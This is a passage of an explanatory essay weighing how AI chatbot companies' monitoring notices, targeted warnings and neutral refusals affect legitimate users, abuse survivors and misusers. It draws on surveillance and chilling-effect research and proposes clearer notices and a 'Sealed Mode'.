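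Monitoring notices can do more harm to people in crisis. Someone who is thinking about suicide may read "we may contact the police" and close the chat, although OpenAI's stated reason for referring users to the police is a risk of harm to others. A notice that doesn't mention this condition could frighten people whom the policy doesn't cover. Even a message that offers confidential help can leave people afraid of prison, as calls to the helpline on the Pornhub warning showed.

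Survivors of abuse may be watched by their abusers, who are more dangerous to them than a company is. Song and colleagues cite earlier research describing a woman whose former husband had logged into her Google account to track her. If a company emails a survivor that she asked a forbidden question about spyware, an abuser who reads her email learns that she is looking for it. A warning inside the chat is somewhat safer, unless he can also open the chat history.

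Shared accounts also weaken warnings as a deterrent. One person whom Song and colleagues interviewed knew of ten people sharing a ChatGPT account. If one of them misused it, the other nine might see the warning even though they had done nothing wrong, and the person responsible might never see it.

### A general notice, a targeted warning or a neutral refusal

A general notice reaches far more people than a targeted warning, so a small effect on each person can add up. Suppose 50,000 of the million requests concern sensitive subjects and a notice prevents 5% of these, about the fall reported in Tucker's 2014 summary. The notice would then prevent 2,500 requests, almost all of them legitimate. A targeted warning with a 1% error rate would wrongly reach about 10,000 people, and it would have to deter a quarter of them to do as much damage. With a 0.1% error rate, it would wrongly reach 999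 people and do less damage even if all of them gave up.

This calculation counts only one question per person, and a targeted warning probably frightens each recipient more. In Penney's survey, a legal notice addressed to the respondent was one of the situations that put people off most. Marthews and Tucker also observe in their 2017 research review, *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, that openly watching one person signals more interest in that person than mass surveillance does. If each wrongly warned user avoided the subject for months, the targeted warning could easily become the more harmful of the two.

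A neutral refusal that states the rule and offers a lawful alternative also stops the support worker from getting her answer. The rating experiments found that refusals annoy people, but this one gives her no reason to fear for her account, so she is more likely to explain what she needs. It may also deter misuse nearly as well. In the Australian trials, a plain offer of help deterred at least as many men as a plain message about police tracking.

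A threat is easier to justify after several flagged attempts, when a larger share of the people who receive it are misusers. Even then, the company should first check whether the person keeps asking because of their job. The support worker and the man can both reach a fourth attempt, but a reviewer who reads all four requests should usually be able to tell them apart.

### The case for telling people anyway

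If notices discourage honest questions, a company might be tempted to monitor users without telling them. It would lose any deterrent effect, but it could still detect misuse and close accounts without alarming legitimate users.

The events of 2013 show the weakness of this plan. The NSA's slides, which Marthews and Tucker reproduce, list Microsoft as a source of data from September 2007 and Google from January 2009. Any chilling effect came only after newspapers published the leaks, so secrecy had delayed the reaction by more than four years. People also learned about the monitoring from journalists instead of from the companies they had trusted. A chatbot company would find it even harder to keep the secret, because every police referral can lead to a court case in which the chats are evidence.

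The lack of a chilling effect isn't a benefit if users speak freely only because they wrongly think nobody can read their chats. Someone who describes an illness or an affair to a chatbot under that belief has not agreed to let a reviewer see it. She might have asked anyway if she had known, perhaps leaving out her name, but she can't make that choice if she isn't told about the monitoring.

Christakis therefore recommends a clear notice in the interface that people may review chats and, where feasible, a message to users when staff review theirs. That message would let the support worker correct a misunderstanding before it led to a ban. It would also alert someone planning an attack, so a company would need to delay the message in the few cases it refers to the police.

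Notices can also give companies an excuse. Christakis argues that a company shifts responsibility onto users when it tells them not to share secrets but designs a product that invites them to. He proposes a "Sealed Mode" for subjects such as health, with no advertising, no training on the chats and as little human review as possible. Misusers would presumably try to hide there, but a refusal doesn't require anyone to read the conversation, so a company could keep its refusals as strict in that mode as elsewhere. It would give up some of its ability to punish misuse, which is reasonable for questions about an illness but not for questions about chemical weapons.

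For ordinary chats, a notice could remove some of the unnecessary fear by saying, "Staff may read chats that our systems flag. Asking about a sensitive subject will not, by itself, get your account closed." OpenAI's help page makes a promise similar to the second sentence, but a notice would show it to people before they ask.
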